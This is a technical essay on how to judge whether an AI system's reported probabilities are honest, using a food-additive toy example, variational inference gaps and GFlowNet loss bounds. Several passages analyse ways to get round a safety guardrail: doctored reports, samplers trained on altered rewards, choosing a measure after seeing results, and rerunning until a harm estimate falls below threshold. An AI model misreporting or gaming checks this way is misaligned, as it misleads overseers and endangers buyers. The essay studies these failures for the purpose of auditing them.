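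Dagum and Luby also found a large class of easier problems. Huggins reports that their 1997 algorithm quickly gives good approximations when no conditional probability is extreme. For each outcome, the ratio of its highest to its lowest probability across the settings of its causes must not grow too fast with the size of the network. In the additive example the largest ratio is 90, because harm has a probability of 0.90 under theory 3 and 0.01 under theory 1. A relationship that holds with certainty makes the ratio infinite, and the puzzle is built from such relationships. This matters for Scientist AI because its statements include mathematics and computer code, where one thing often follows from another with certainty.

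Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, turn random noise into a sample step by step. Engineers also use them as priors, for instance to draw sharp images from the posterior given a blurred scan. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues proved in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) that sampling from the posterior can be infeasible even when the prior is easy to represent and sample. Their proof requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

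Gupta and colleagues start with a random string s and a one-way function f. Each sample contains s and a disguised copy of f(s), so generating samples is easy. The sampler is then given only the disguised copy, with a little noise, and must sample the rest from the posterior. A correct sample reveals an s that produces the observed f(s), so drawing one requires inverting f. The disguise hides f(s) in fine detail that noise washes out, so that a network of reasonable size can represent the prior.

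The theorem also covers crude samplers, including any method that, for at least 90% of observations, gets within 0.1 of the right answer with 90% probability. Rejection sampling works by drawing from the prior until a sample matches the observation, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, Gupta and colleagues show that no general method is much faster. This limit also applies to amortization, because a network that engineers could both train and run quickly would itself be a fast method.

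These are all worst-case results. They show that some problems can't be solved by any fast method. They don't show that questions about food additives are among those problems, and the three-theory problem takes a minute by hand. But they do rule out a general promise that a system will always be close to P_n, however much its designers improve it.

### An ideal can still be a yardstick

Some epistemologists think it matters that nobody can reach the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a similar dispute over whether people ought to have fully consistent beliefs. Some philosophers conclude that full consistency can't be the right norm because nobody can check all their beliefs against one another.

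Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, defends the Bayesian ideal by arguing that rationality comes in degrees. In a review of the book, Jackson explains that Staffel sees Bayesian rationality as like learning a language, where every improvement helps, and unlike competing for a dream job, where coming second brings no benefit. People whose probabilities are closer to obeying the laws of probability lose less to a bookmaker who exploits their inconsistencies, and some ways of removing those inconsistencies are guaranteed to make their probabilities more accurate.

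Applied to samplers, this means that a network deserves credit for being close to P_n, but how close it is depends on the measure. Staffel discusses four measures, including the KL divergence, and they can rank the same networks differently. The poorly trained sampler gives the three theories probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. Suppose a second sampler gives them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. By total variation distance, the second is further from P_n, at 0.183 against 0.150, but by KL(Q to P_n) it is slightly closer, at 0.087 nats against 0.094. It also puts the chance of harm at 0.276, which is almost exactly right. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make either network look more honest.

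The ideal also requires certainty about every logical truth. Staffel considers two logic students faced with an unfamiliar formula that is true in all circumstances. One gives it a probability of 0.5, and the other is certain of it without having worked it out. The second student's certainty matches the Bayesian ideal, though most people would think the first student more reasonable. Staffel suggests that certainty is the rational attitude, but that the second student does not hold it rationally. Jackson doubts this, because it implies that people's evidence supports conclusions they could never reach.

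An AI system would face this problem constantly. Suppose known chemistry determines whether the additive binds to a liver protein, but working out the answer would take a year of calculation. If the exact posterior is conditioned on that chemistry, it is already 0 or 1. A system that correctly guessed 1 would match it perfectly, while one that answered 0.5 because it had not done the calculation would be off by 0.5. Measuring honesty by closeness to the exact posterior would therefore rate the guess as more honest, which is hard to accept.

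### The best affordable posterior

We could instead use a budget standard, under which a report is honest if it is as close to P_n as any method could get with a stated amount of time, memory and training.

The idea comes from work on bounded rationality. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, wanted economists to replace their perfectly rational decision makers with ones limited to the information and computing capacity that real organisms have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Icard asks when an approximately Bayesian agent would be rational once the resources that computation uses are taken into account.

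The definition needs to compare methods across a whole range of questions, chosen in advance. For a single question, a program that only prints the exact answer, "0.285", fits any compute budget, so the best answer within the budget is always the exact one. The best method across the whole range may still do badly on a particular additive, just as the best shared network may.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to make this precise. In classical information theory, an encrypted message carries a lot of information about an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. To anyone else it is useless. The theory therefore fixes a family of predictors, V, and asks how much the input X helps the best of them to predict Y:

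I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves without seeing X, and the second is the lowest that any achieves after seeing X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's measure of information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that with a smaller V, decrypting a message increases the usable information even though it adds no facts about the world.

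Suppose the company had stored its rat trial data as raw instrument traces that a small network can't interpret. The best such a network can do is ignore the file and average over the prior, which gives a 0.157 chance of harm, so 0.157 is an honest report by the budget standard.

The same subtraction works for a single case, where the result is negative if the predictor would have done better without the input. For a buyer who does fall ill, with a baseline risk of 0.157, the exact calculation gains 0.86 bits from the trial and the poorly trained sampler gains 0.12. The sampler with altered rewards gets −0.28 bits because it was given a worrying result and reported a lower risk than a system that had never seen the trial.

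*Usable information* describes limits on reading data. The most developed account of limits on reasoning is *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it has more time to compute. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The algorithm is good enough if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits at these prices.

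A reasoner of this kind would eventually assign about 10% probability to the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, long before it could compute that digit. The exact answer is 0 or 1, but no fast trader has a pattern to exploit. This matches the common-sense verdict on the student who answered 0.5. However, the guarantee only limits a trader's total profit over unlimited time. It doesn't show that any one price on any one day is reasonable, which is what a buyer of the additive cares about.

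Not everyone accepts that limited resources change what it is rational to believe. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* grants that "rational given resource constraints" may be useful for research, but calls it undermotivated as an account of epistemic rationality. The same doubt applies to honesty. A small network that ignores the trial can be excused for reporting 0.157, but the evidence still supports a different value.

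### Who sets the budget?

Under the budget standard, a developer who sets the budget can choose how demanding honesty will be. The standard is the same as the posterior standard when the budget is unlimited, but if the budget covers only the company's existing network and one forward pass, 0.171 counts as the best answer because it is the only one available.

Somebody else has to set the computing budget before the answer is known. Evans and colleagues' test for negligent falsehoods in effect does this, because its standard is what an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognized, not what this one did. A regulator could also tie the budget to the stakes and require more computation for a new additive than for a recipe. In either case, usually nobody can identify the best possible method for a given budget, so in practice the comparison would be with the best method known.

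The additive system could have improved its answer with very little extra computation by multiplying each sampled theory's prior by its likelihood, as the statistician did. Doing this for all three theories gives 0.285. Drawing more samples would not have helped. Bengio's blog post proposes a similar but more general approach, in which a system could keep training or estimate its own error at run time. The post also warns that sampling can't reveal a theory that the network never produces.

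If a system could do this and doesn't, whether it is honest depends on the reason. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian decision maker never lowers expected utility by looking at free evidence before choosing. Computation isn't evidence and is never quite free, but skipping a few multiplications needs a reason when they could decide whether people are poisoned. If nobody realized the answer could be improved, "negligent" is a better word than "dishonest". If the engineers skipped the step because they liked 0.171, the report is strategic, and "dishonest" fits.

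The opposite trick is to keep computing until you get the answer you want. With 20 draws from the exact posterior, the estimate still falls below 0.20 about one time in nine, and the additive gets past the guardrail. An engineer who reruns the system up to five times and keeps the first figure below 0.20 will therefore succeed almost half the time, with every run within budget. Bengio and colleagues guard against this by requiring that every choice made outside the Predictor follow explicit, audited criteria, so a rule for when to stop computing would have to be written down where others can check it.

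The table applies each standard to the additive. It assumes the original prior and a budget large enough for the hand calculation, except for the network that can't interpret the trial.

| System | Harm reported | Matches the truth (0.90)? | Sincere? | Matches the exact posterior (0.285)? | Best affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.285 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly trained sampler | 0.171 | No | Yes | No | No |
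| Sampler trained on altered rewards | 0.129 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exact sampler with a doctored report | 0.129 | No | No | No | No |
| Exact sampler that always reports 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Small network that can't interpret the trial | 0.157 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The small network passes the budget test, and a guardrail that relied on it would still allow the sale. Buyers would need to know how limited the network was, as well as the figure it produced.

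The poorly trained sampler fails that test only because three theories are easy to list. If the hypotheses were the roughly 10^30 combinations of a hundred unstated true-or-false facts, we would have to find out why the network fell short before we could tell whether a better answer was possible with the compute available.

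## How the gap divides into parts in variational networks

The inference gap of a variational network consists of an approximation gap, which more training can't remove, and an amortization gap, which more training can often reduce. Researchers therefore try to measure the two separately.

### The shortfall in the lower bound

For any theory, dividing prior times likelihood by the posterior probability gives the evidence. In the additive example, 0.14/0.467, 0.10/0.333 and 0.06/0.200 all equal 0.30. So for every h,

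log P(D) = log [P(D | h) × P(h) / P(h | D)].

We can multiply and divide by Q(h) inside the logarithm, then average over theories drawn from Q. The left side doesn't depend on h, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

log P(D) = Σ Q(h) × log [P(D | h) × P(h) / Q(h)] + Σ Q(h) × log [Q(h) / P(h | D)].

The sum containing the prior and likelihood is the evidence lower bound, L(Q), and the other sum is KL(Q to P_n). The bound is therefore below the log evidence by exactly KL(Q to P_n), which is the inference gap.

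Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided this shortfall by inserting Q*, the member of the family with the highest bound for the input in question:

log P(D) − L(Q) = [log P(D) − L(Q*)] + [L(Q*) − L(Q)].

The bracket containing log P(D) is the approximation gap, which equals KL(Q* to P_n), and the other bracket is the amortization gap. Kim and colleagues' remedy for the approximation gap is a richer variational family, and their remedy for the amortization gap is better optimization for each individual input.

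Two later papers define the amortization gap more narrowly than Cremer and colleagues do. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) counts only the loss that would remain at the best possible setting of the shared network, and uses "optimization gap" for the loss that arises because training never reached that setting. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise ties the term to the limited expressivity of the shared function. Cremer and colleagues include both losses. Using "amortization gap" for the whole inference gap is harmless when the variational family contains the exact posterior, because the approximation gap is then zero. Otherwise, it can suggest that a better-trained network would remove the approximation gap, which training cannot do.

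### Two unknowns that move together

Suppose the company wants to know how fast the liver absorbs and clears the additive. A trial that measures the level of additive in the liver mainly shows the difference between the two rates. Absorption and clearance could both be fast or both be slow, but fast absorption with slow clearance would have left more additive than the trial found.

Let the exact posterior over the two rates be a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on zero, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each rate and treats the rates as independent.

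The member of this family that minimizes KL(Q to P_n) has the right means, but its standard deviations are 0.6 instead of 1. Each variance is 0.36 (1 − 0.8²), which is the variance one rate would have if the other were known. The approximation gap is ½ × log(1/0.36), or 0.511 nats. If the trained network's mean for the absorption rate is also off by 0.3, that error adds an amortization gap of 0.3²/(2 × 0.36), or 0.125 nats.

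A toxicologist now asks for the probability that absorption lies more than 1.5 units from zero, and the probability that the two rates differ by more than 1.5. The last row of the table shows an independent distribution for each rate, with the correct standard deviation.

| Distribution | KL(Q to P_n), nats | Absorption beyond 1.5 | Difference beyond 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
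| Best member of the family | 0.511 | 0.012 | 0.077 |
| Network with one misplaced mean | 0.636 | 0.024 | 0.096 |
| Independent, standard deviations of 1 | 1.267 | 0.134 | 0.289 |

On the absorption question, the network is more accurate than the best member of its own family, because its misplaced mean happens to push one tail outward. The distribution with the largest gap is exactly right on this question but the least accurate on the difference. A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer to any particular question.

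The table also shows that these networks, usually described as overconfident, can also be underconfident. The best member understates the probability of extreme absorption by a factor of eleven, but overstates the probability of a large difference between the rates by a factor of four, even though the trial measured that difference best. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) reports the same pattern in linear regression. The approximation understates variance on average but overstates it along the direction in which the data lie, so its predictions can be too uncertain for inputs like those it was fitted to.

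### Narrow answers and lost modes

The standard deviations shrink to 0.6 because KL(Q to P_n) penalizes Q for sampling values that are improbable under the exact posterior, but not for missing probable ones. A wider Q would often sample fast absorption with slow clearance, a combination that has almost no probability under the exact posterior.

The same asymmetry explains why networks lose modes. Suppose the exact posterior puts 90% of its probability in a bump around 0 and 10% in a bump around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, while the network can output only a single bump. Minimizing KL(Q to P_n) places that bump on the larger mode and leaves the other uncovered, which adds −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, to the divergence. In general, dropping well-separated modes that hold a fraction m of the probability adds −log(1 − m). Losing a catastrophic possibility with a 1% posterior probability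 would add only 0.01 nats, which few engineers would notice in a training curve.

Minimizing KL(P_n to Q) instead produces a bump with the same mean and variance as the exact posterior, centered on 1 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The bump covers both modes, but it assigns a probability of 0.23 to values between 3 and 7, compared with about 0.001 under the exact posterior. It assigns only 0.03 to values above 7, compared with 0.10 under the exact posterior. A network trained in this direction can therefore still understate the probability of a rare danger, though it no longer puts that probability near zero.

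*Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) describes both tendencies as general. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes them precise for Gaussians with independent coordinates, using entropy as a measure of overall spread. In this case, minimizing KL(Q to P_n) understates the entropy and minimizing KL(P_n to Q) overstates it.

If the family contains the exact posterior, both directions of the KL divergence have the same minimum. Some designers combine them. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) proves that a KL(P_n to Q) term in the training objective widens a variance that is too small and narrows one that is too large. The proof assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which the encoder can represent the exact variance, so it doesn't show what happens when the family is too restrictive.

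### What Cremer and colleagues measured

Cremer and colleagues studied variational autoencoders, which consist of two networks trained together. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image, and so supplies the likelihood. The encoder, a variational network, infers those numbers from an image. The exact posterior here is the one implied by the trained decoder.

The researchers trained these models on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and simplified color photographs (CIFAR-10). To find L(Q*), they optimized the approximate posterior separately for each image instead of using the encoder. This was slow, so they used only 1,000 digits, 1,000 clothing pictures and 100 photographs. They estimated the log evidence with two computationally intensive sampling methods and kept the higher result, since both give lower bounds. A check on simulated images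 suggested that these estimates were accurate to about 0.1 nats for digits and clothing and 1 nat for photographs.

The experiments compared a family of independent Gaussians with a flexible family that bends a Gaussian into more complex shapes. All figures are in nats per training image.

| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Independent | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
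| Digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Clothing | Independent | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| Photographs | Independent | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
| Photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

For the photographs, most of the error came from the encoder's choice of distribution, and using a more flexible family of distributions did not reduce that part. These were small networks from 2018, so we can infer little about current systems from the error sizes, but researchers still use the method of separating the two errors.

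With the independent family, enlarging the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap for clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. The total inference gap fell only from 7.28 to 6.74 nats, because the approximation gap grew. The larger encoder was trained with a new decoder, so the exact posterior changed too.

Another experiment avoided this problem by keeping one decoder fixed and retraining only the encoder, with no hidden layers. Switching from independent Gaussians to a flexible family reduced the amortization gap from 43.22 nats to about 13, but reduced the approximation gap only from 1.91 to between 0.43 and 0.78. The flexible family's extra parameters had mostly helped the weak encoder choose better approximations. A developer who credits such an improvement to a richer family may therefore be wrong about its cause.

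Cremer and colleagues also found that the decoder adapts to the encoder's limits. Models trained with independent Gaussians had exact posteriors that independent Gaussians fit fairly well. Larger decoders adapted more, and the approximation gap fell from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder to 1.63 with four.

When a system learns its own likelihoods, training can narrow the gap by moving the exact posterior toward what the network can easily report. In the additive example, that would be like changing how probable theory 3 makes raised liver enzymes because the network represented theory 3 poorly. Closeness to P_n is therefore a meaningful test of honesty only if the likelihoods are fixed or somebody checks them separately.

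### Inputs the network has not seen before

Buyers care about additives that weren't in the training data. Cremer and colleagues noticed that their encoders overfitted more than their decoders, and that the larger encoder did worse on new images than a smaller one with a flexible variational family.

Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) isolated this problem in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*. Their generalization gap is the loss from using the trained encoder on new inputs instead of the best member of the family. It can be large even if the amortization gap on the training data is zero. They trained an autoencoder on digits until its test score worsened, then froze the decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images. With the retrained encoder, the test score barely changed however long the decoder had trained, so most of the overfitting had been in the encoder.

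Nobody can retrain on future questions, so Zhang and colleagues proposed training the encoder half on real images and half on images generated by the decoder. On black-and-white digits, this reduced the negative lower bound on test images from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel. Because the decoder was fixed, the whole improvement, about 7 nats per image, was a reduction in KL(Q to P_n). Training on generated images alone worked less well because they didn't resemble real ones closely enough, and an honest AI that practiced on invented questions would face the same difficulty.

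A different remedy is to restrict the encoder. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argued that a more expressive encoder is not always better. They added noise to the encoder's inputs during training, which forces the encoder to give similar inputs similar posteriors. In their best-performing version, the inference gap on new images fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for object silhouettes. It rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, for characters from many alphabets. The decoder modeled new images better on all three datasets.

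Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of noise to their own encoders and got much of the improvement on digits (0.191 bits per pixel at the best noise level) but almost none on photographs. Shu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the best encoder trained with noise outputs a weighted average of the settings that suit nearby training examples. This is a drawback for safety, because if a toxic additive closely resembles twenty harmless ones, the averaging will pull its estimate toward theirs.

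### When one network can serve every input

*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) shows that the structure of the problem determines whether a shared network with enough capacity can match the result of optimizing for each input separately. A network that sees one observation at a time must give the same answer for identical observations, so the amortization gap can close only if identical observations have the same best approximation.

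This holds in what Margossian and Blei call simple hierarchical models, where every observation has its own hidden cause and the cases are linked only through shared parameters. For instance, each rat might have its own sensitivity to the additive, while all the rats share the additive's average toxicity. Margossian and Blei prove that, among the models they consider, only this structure guarantees an ideal shared function.

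Inferring each hidden state from its own reading alone fails when hidden states influence one another over time. Two identical enzyme readings can mean different things if one follows a week of normal readings and the other a week of rising ones. Sometimes a slightly larger input is enough, such as the current and previous readings together. But for hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends on the one before, Margossian and Blei prove that in general no function of only part of the data is enough, however large the network.

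Where an ideal function exists, a fairly small encoder can be enough. On 10,000 clothing images, an encoder with two hidden layers of 64 units did as well as optimizing for each image separately. In a simpler nonlinear problem, four units per layer were enough, although some runs failed to converge because of poor starting points. These results apply to the data used for fitting, and Margossian and Blei leave open how accurate the encoder would be on new data.

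Even a perfect encoder generally leaves an approximation gap, as *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) notes for models of repeated measurements on many subjects. In the example of the two rates, a perfect encoder's approximate posterior would still be 0.511 nats from the exact posterior.

A network can also lose information it was given. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) studies networks that predict the rest of a curve from measurements of it. The networks summarize the measurements by averaging a set of features over all the points. In the paper's smallest example, measurements at positions 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average as measurements at 0.45 and 0.55, so the network has to give the same answer for both pairs. The exact posterior variance is 0.30 for the widely spaced pair and 0.94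 for the close pair.

The variational family in this analysis contains the exact posterior, so the amortization gap is the whole inference gap for the hidden variables. Also averaging products of features lets the network distinguish the two pairs. With 500 measurements and three features, this cut the gap from 0.0014 to 0.000028 nats. The network's variance had a separate error, because it depended partly on the measurements' values, while the exact variance depends only on where they were taken. The resulting scatter stayed about the same from 5 measurements to 1,000.

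*Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to adjust the encoder's otherwise shared weights for each input. This still takes a single pass, whereas other methods refine the answer by further optimization after the input arrives. On synthetic data with a known posterior and a fixed decoder, the lower bound rose from −7.83 to −6.36, so the inference gap shrank by 1.47 nats. Much of this came from increasing the number of parameters from 20 to 68, since an ordinary encoder with 68 parameters reached −6.84. The bound also improved on new images, from −79.42 to −78.68 for digits, but the decoder kept training in those experiments, so some of the gain may have come from a better model of the images.

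### Inputs the network is never given

Designers sometimes withhold information from an encoder, especially in systems that process events in order. The exact posterior for Monday's hidden state may depend on Tuesday's reading, but a network meant to answer on Monday can't use it. Ideally, the network would average over Tuesday's possible readings. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) proves that training on the usual lower bound does not produce this average.

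They show that the best shared answer averages the logarithms of the possible posteriors, not the posteriors themselves:

Q(h) ∝ exp( average of log P(h | all the data) over the missing data ).

This amounts to multiplying the posteriors together, so a single one that makes a theory very improbable can nearly veto it.

The additive example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the training records include a later liver scan, which shows build-up with probability 0.95 if theory 3 is true and 0.01 otherwise. The network has to answer before the scan, when the right probability for theory 3 is 0.20. The scan would show build-up 19.8% of the time, which would raise that probability to 0.960. Otherwise, the probability would fall to 0.012. Averaging these two figures, weighted by how often each result occurs, gives 0.20 again. But averaging the logarithms of the probabilities for all three theories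 with the same weights and then rescaling gives probabilities of 0.552, 0.394 and 0.053, which lowers the chance of harm from 0.285 to 0.172.

That is almost exactly what the poorly trained sampler reported, even though this network's family contains the exact posterior and its training objective has reached its minimum. Bayer and colleagues call this loss the conditioning gap. It can remain when the approximation and amortization gaps are both zero, and neither a larger network nor a richer family removes it. Training with KL(P_n to Q) would avoid it here, because the shared answer that minimizes that divergence is the ordinary average.

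The conditioning gap disappears if the data withheld from the encoder would not change the posterior, for example because the current reading already reveals the hidden state. Bayer and colleagues suspect that such cases are overrepresented in earlier studies that found little benefit from giving the encoder all the data. In their own tests on traffic flow, handwritten digits and aerial vehicle flight, encoders with the full data led to better models and better predictions several steps ahead.

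Averaging logarithms can cause problems even when the network has all the data. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good answer to a particular question, so it seems sensible to train for the question directly. *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions* (Feng and Huan, 2026) trains one approximation to the posterior and another to the predictive distribution. The exact predictive objective contains the logarithm of an average over theories, which is hard to optimize, so the method uses the average of the logarithms instead. This gives an upper bound on the KL divergence from the learned prediction to the exact one.

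The bound is tight only when the plausible theories make similar predictions, and the three theories of the additive disagree sharply. Minimizing the bound alone would make the reported chance of harm 0.121, even if the posterior over theories were exact. Feng and Huan add terms that push the mean and variance of the learned prediction toward those of the exact one. For a yes-or-no outcome the mean is the probability, so these terms would pull the report back toward the exact value of 0.285. In their own examples, from simple formulas to a simulation of a solid under load, the combined method predicted more accurately than approximating the posterior and then sampling predictions from it.

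## What a GFlowNet's training loss guarantees about its samples

A GFlowNet's balance loss has an ideal value of zero, so it is easier to interpret than a variational network's lower bound, which doesn't show how far the network is from the exact posterior. If the loss is zero for every way of building every object, the network samples exactly from P_n, so the loss meets Bengio and colleagues' requirement that only the exact posterior minimizes the objective. In practice, training stops before the loss reaches zero and evaluates it on only some of the objects, so the guarantee from a small loss depends heavily on which objects were included.

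### Flows and policies

We can picture a GFlowNet as a network of pipes whose junctions are partly built objects. Water enters at the start, where nothing has been built, and drains out at the finished objects. The network is balanced when the flow into each junction equals the flow out, and the flow reaching each finished object equals its reward.

Suppose the additive sampler first decides whether the additive is inert and, if it isn't, chooses between theories 2 and 3. The total reward is 0.30, so 0.30 units of water enter. Of these, 0.14 flow to theory 1 and 0.16 to the half-built theory "not inert". From there, 0.10 flow to theory 2 and 0.06 to theory 3.

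The forward policy gives the probability of each next step. In a balanced system, that probability is the step's share of the flow leaving the current state. Here the sampler should choose "not inert" with probability 0.533 (0.16/0.30), then theory 3 with probability 0.375 (0.06/0.16). The product is 0.20, the exact posterior probability of theory 3.

The backward policy gives the probability that an object came from each of its possible predecessors. Each theory about the additive has only one predecessor, so all these probabilities are 1. But a causal theory with two arrows can be built in two orders, and the backward policy determines how to divide the reward between them. Designers can choose any division. As *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) explains, each backward policy has exactly one forward policy that matches it.

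The detailed balance loss checks one step at a time. For a step from s to s′, with F(s) for the flow through s, balance requires

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′),

where P_F and P_B are the forward and backward policies. If s′ is a finished object, F(s′) is its reward. The loss is the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides.

The trajectory balance loss checks a whole path from the start to a finished object x:

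Z × (product of the forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of the backward probabilities).

Z is the network's estimate of the total reward, and the loss is again the squared log ratio. The poorly trained additive sampler reaches theory 3 with probability 0.05. If its Z is correct, the left side is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the right side is 0.06. The loss is then (log 0.25)², or 1.92, compared with only 0.027 for theory 1 and 0.033 for theory 2.

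*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the whole-path loss because step-by-step losses spread corrections slowly. When the sampler finds a high-reward object during training, detailed balance first corrects only the last step toward it, and the sampler must revisit each earlier state before the correction reaches the start. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) compares this to the slow spread of rewards in reinforcement learning. Trajectory balance corrects every step on the path at once, though its gradients can be noisier.

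### When every loss is small

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, derived a bound on total variation distance for losses that are small but not zero. If the trajectory balance loss is at most c² on every path, then

TV ≤ 1 − exp(−2c).

If the loss is at most c² on every path, the two sides of the balance equation differ by a factor of at most e^c. Summing over all paths shows that Z is also within a factor of e^c of the true total reward. Together, these errors mean the network samples each object at no less than exp(−2c) times its correct rate. The learned and exact distributions therefore overlap by at least exp(−2c), so the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − exp(−2c), or about 0.18 when c = 0.1.

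For detailed balance, the errors can accumulate along the path. Twenty steps that are each off by a factor of 1.1 in the same direction put the whole path off by a factor of about 7. If the loss on every step is at most c² and no path has more than L steps, the bound on TV becomes 1 − exp(−2Lc). At c = 0.1 and L = 20, the bound is 0.98, which guarantees almost nothing because TV can never exceed 1.

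A loss with a better guarantee can still produce worse samples. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 positions per side, Lei and colleagues measured a total variation distance of about 0.71 after training with trajectory balance, which has the better guarantee, and 0.14 with detailed balance. Each bound applies only if training has made the loss small everywhere, and training with trajectory balance had not done so.

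The bound can also be very loose, because it depends only on the worst path. The worst log ratio for the poorly trained additive sampler is log 4, so the bound is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, while the actual total variation distance is 0.15.

### Why a small missing mode produces a huge loss

A nearly perfect sampler can still have an enormous loss. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every branch splits the same number of ways and every leaf has a reward of 1 except one, whose reward is a tiny ε. After a network has learned these rewards perfectly, that leaf's reward rises to 1, as if someone had discovered one more valuable object.

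A tree that splits three ways at each of ten levels has 59,049 leaves. If ε is one in a million, the network misses one of them, so TV is about 0.000017. But on the path to that leaf, the network's flow is a million times too small, so the loss is (log 0.000001)², or 191. TV is small because it measures how much probability is in the wrong place. The loss depends on the ratio between the learned and correct flows, which can be extreme even for an object with very little of the total probability.

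This makes training unstable. Lei and colleagues found that a single path often accounted for most of the loss in a training batch, especially on harder tasks. They add the same artificial flow to both sides of the balance equation, which keeps the ratio moderate but makes the check less sensitive. If the added flow totals Δ and the true total reward is Z*, the TV bound grows by a factor of 1 + Δ/Z*, so adding as much flow as there is real reward doubles the bound.

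The large loss is useful for an honest AI because the missing leaf might be the theory that predicts a catastrophe. But the loss appears only if training visits that leaf, and a sampler that gives the leaf almost no probability will rarely visit it on its own.

### A certificate that needs samples from the answer

Nobody can check every path in a large system. Lei and colleagues therefore give a certificate based on random checks. Draw m paths that end in objects sampled from the exact target distribution, and n paths from the trained sampler. If every one of them has a loss of at most c², then with confidence 1 − 2α,

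TV ≤ exp(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

For c = 0.1, 1,000 paths of each kind and 95% confidence, this gives 0.23. The first part, 0.221, covers the small errors that the checks allow. The other two terms, about 0.004 each, cover paths with large losses that the checks missed. If such paths had more than 0.4% of the probability, 1,000 random draws would very probably have included at least one. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the space, so the certificate takes no more paths for a trillion theories than for three.

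However, it needs samples from the target, which is P_n for an AI that reports posterior probabilities. Anyone who could sample from P_n wouldn't need the network. Samples from the network alone can't replace samples from P_n, because they give no information about objects the network never produces.

Lei and colleagues also offer a version for a chosen subset of objects, which needs target samples only from that subset. In their largest experiment, on RNA sequences, the subset was the 10,000 highest-reward sequences found so far, out of about 268 million. This version's certificate covers only the relative probabilities within the subset. It extends to the whole space if the objects outside the subset have little total reward and Z matches the subset's total reward.

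Suppose the additive sampler has never found theory 3. It gives theories 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.583 and 0.417, in the correct ratio, and its Z is 0.24, the sum of their rewards. Its loss is zero on everything it samples, and a certificate for the subset {theory 1, theory 2} would put TV below 0.01. But the true TV over all three theories is 0.20, and the sampler puts the chance of harm at 0.131 when the correct value is 0.285. Only someone who already knew how much reward lay outside the subset could tell that the certificate didn't hold for all three theories.

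### Average loss and coverage

Engineers normally monitor the average loss, not the largest loss on any single path. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) explains that there are usually too many paths to check every one, so training averages the loss over paths drawn from a sampling distribution, which typically changes as the network learns.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved what such an average guarantees. For a sampler that picks an object in one step, their theorem says

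KL(Q to P_n) + KL(P_n to Q) ≤ D × √(2 × K × loss).

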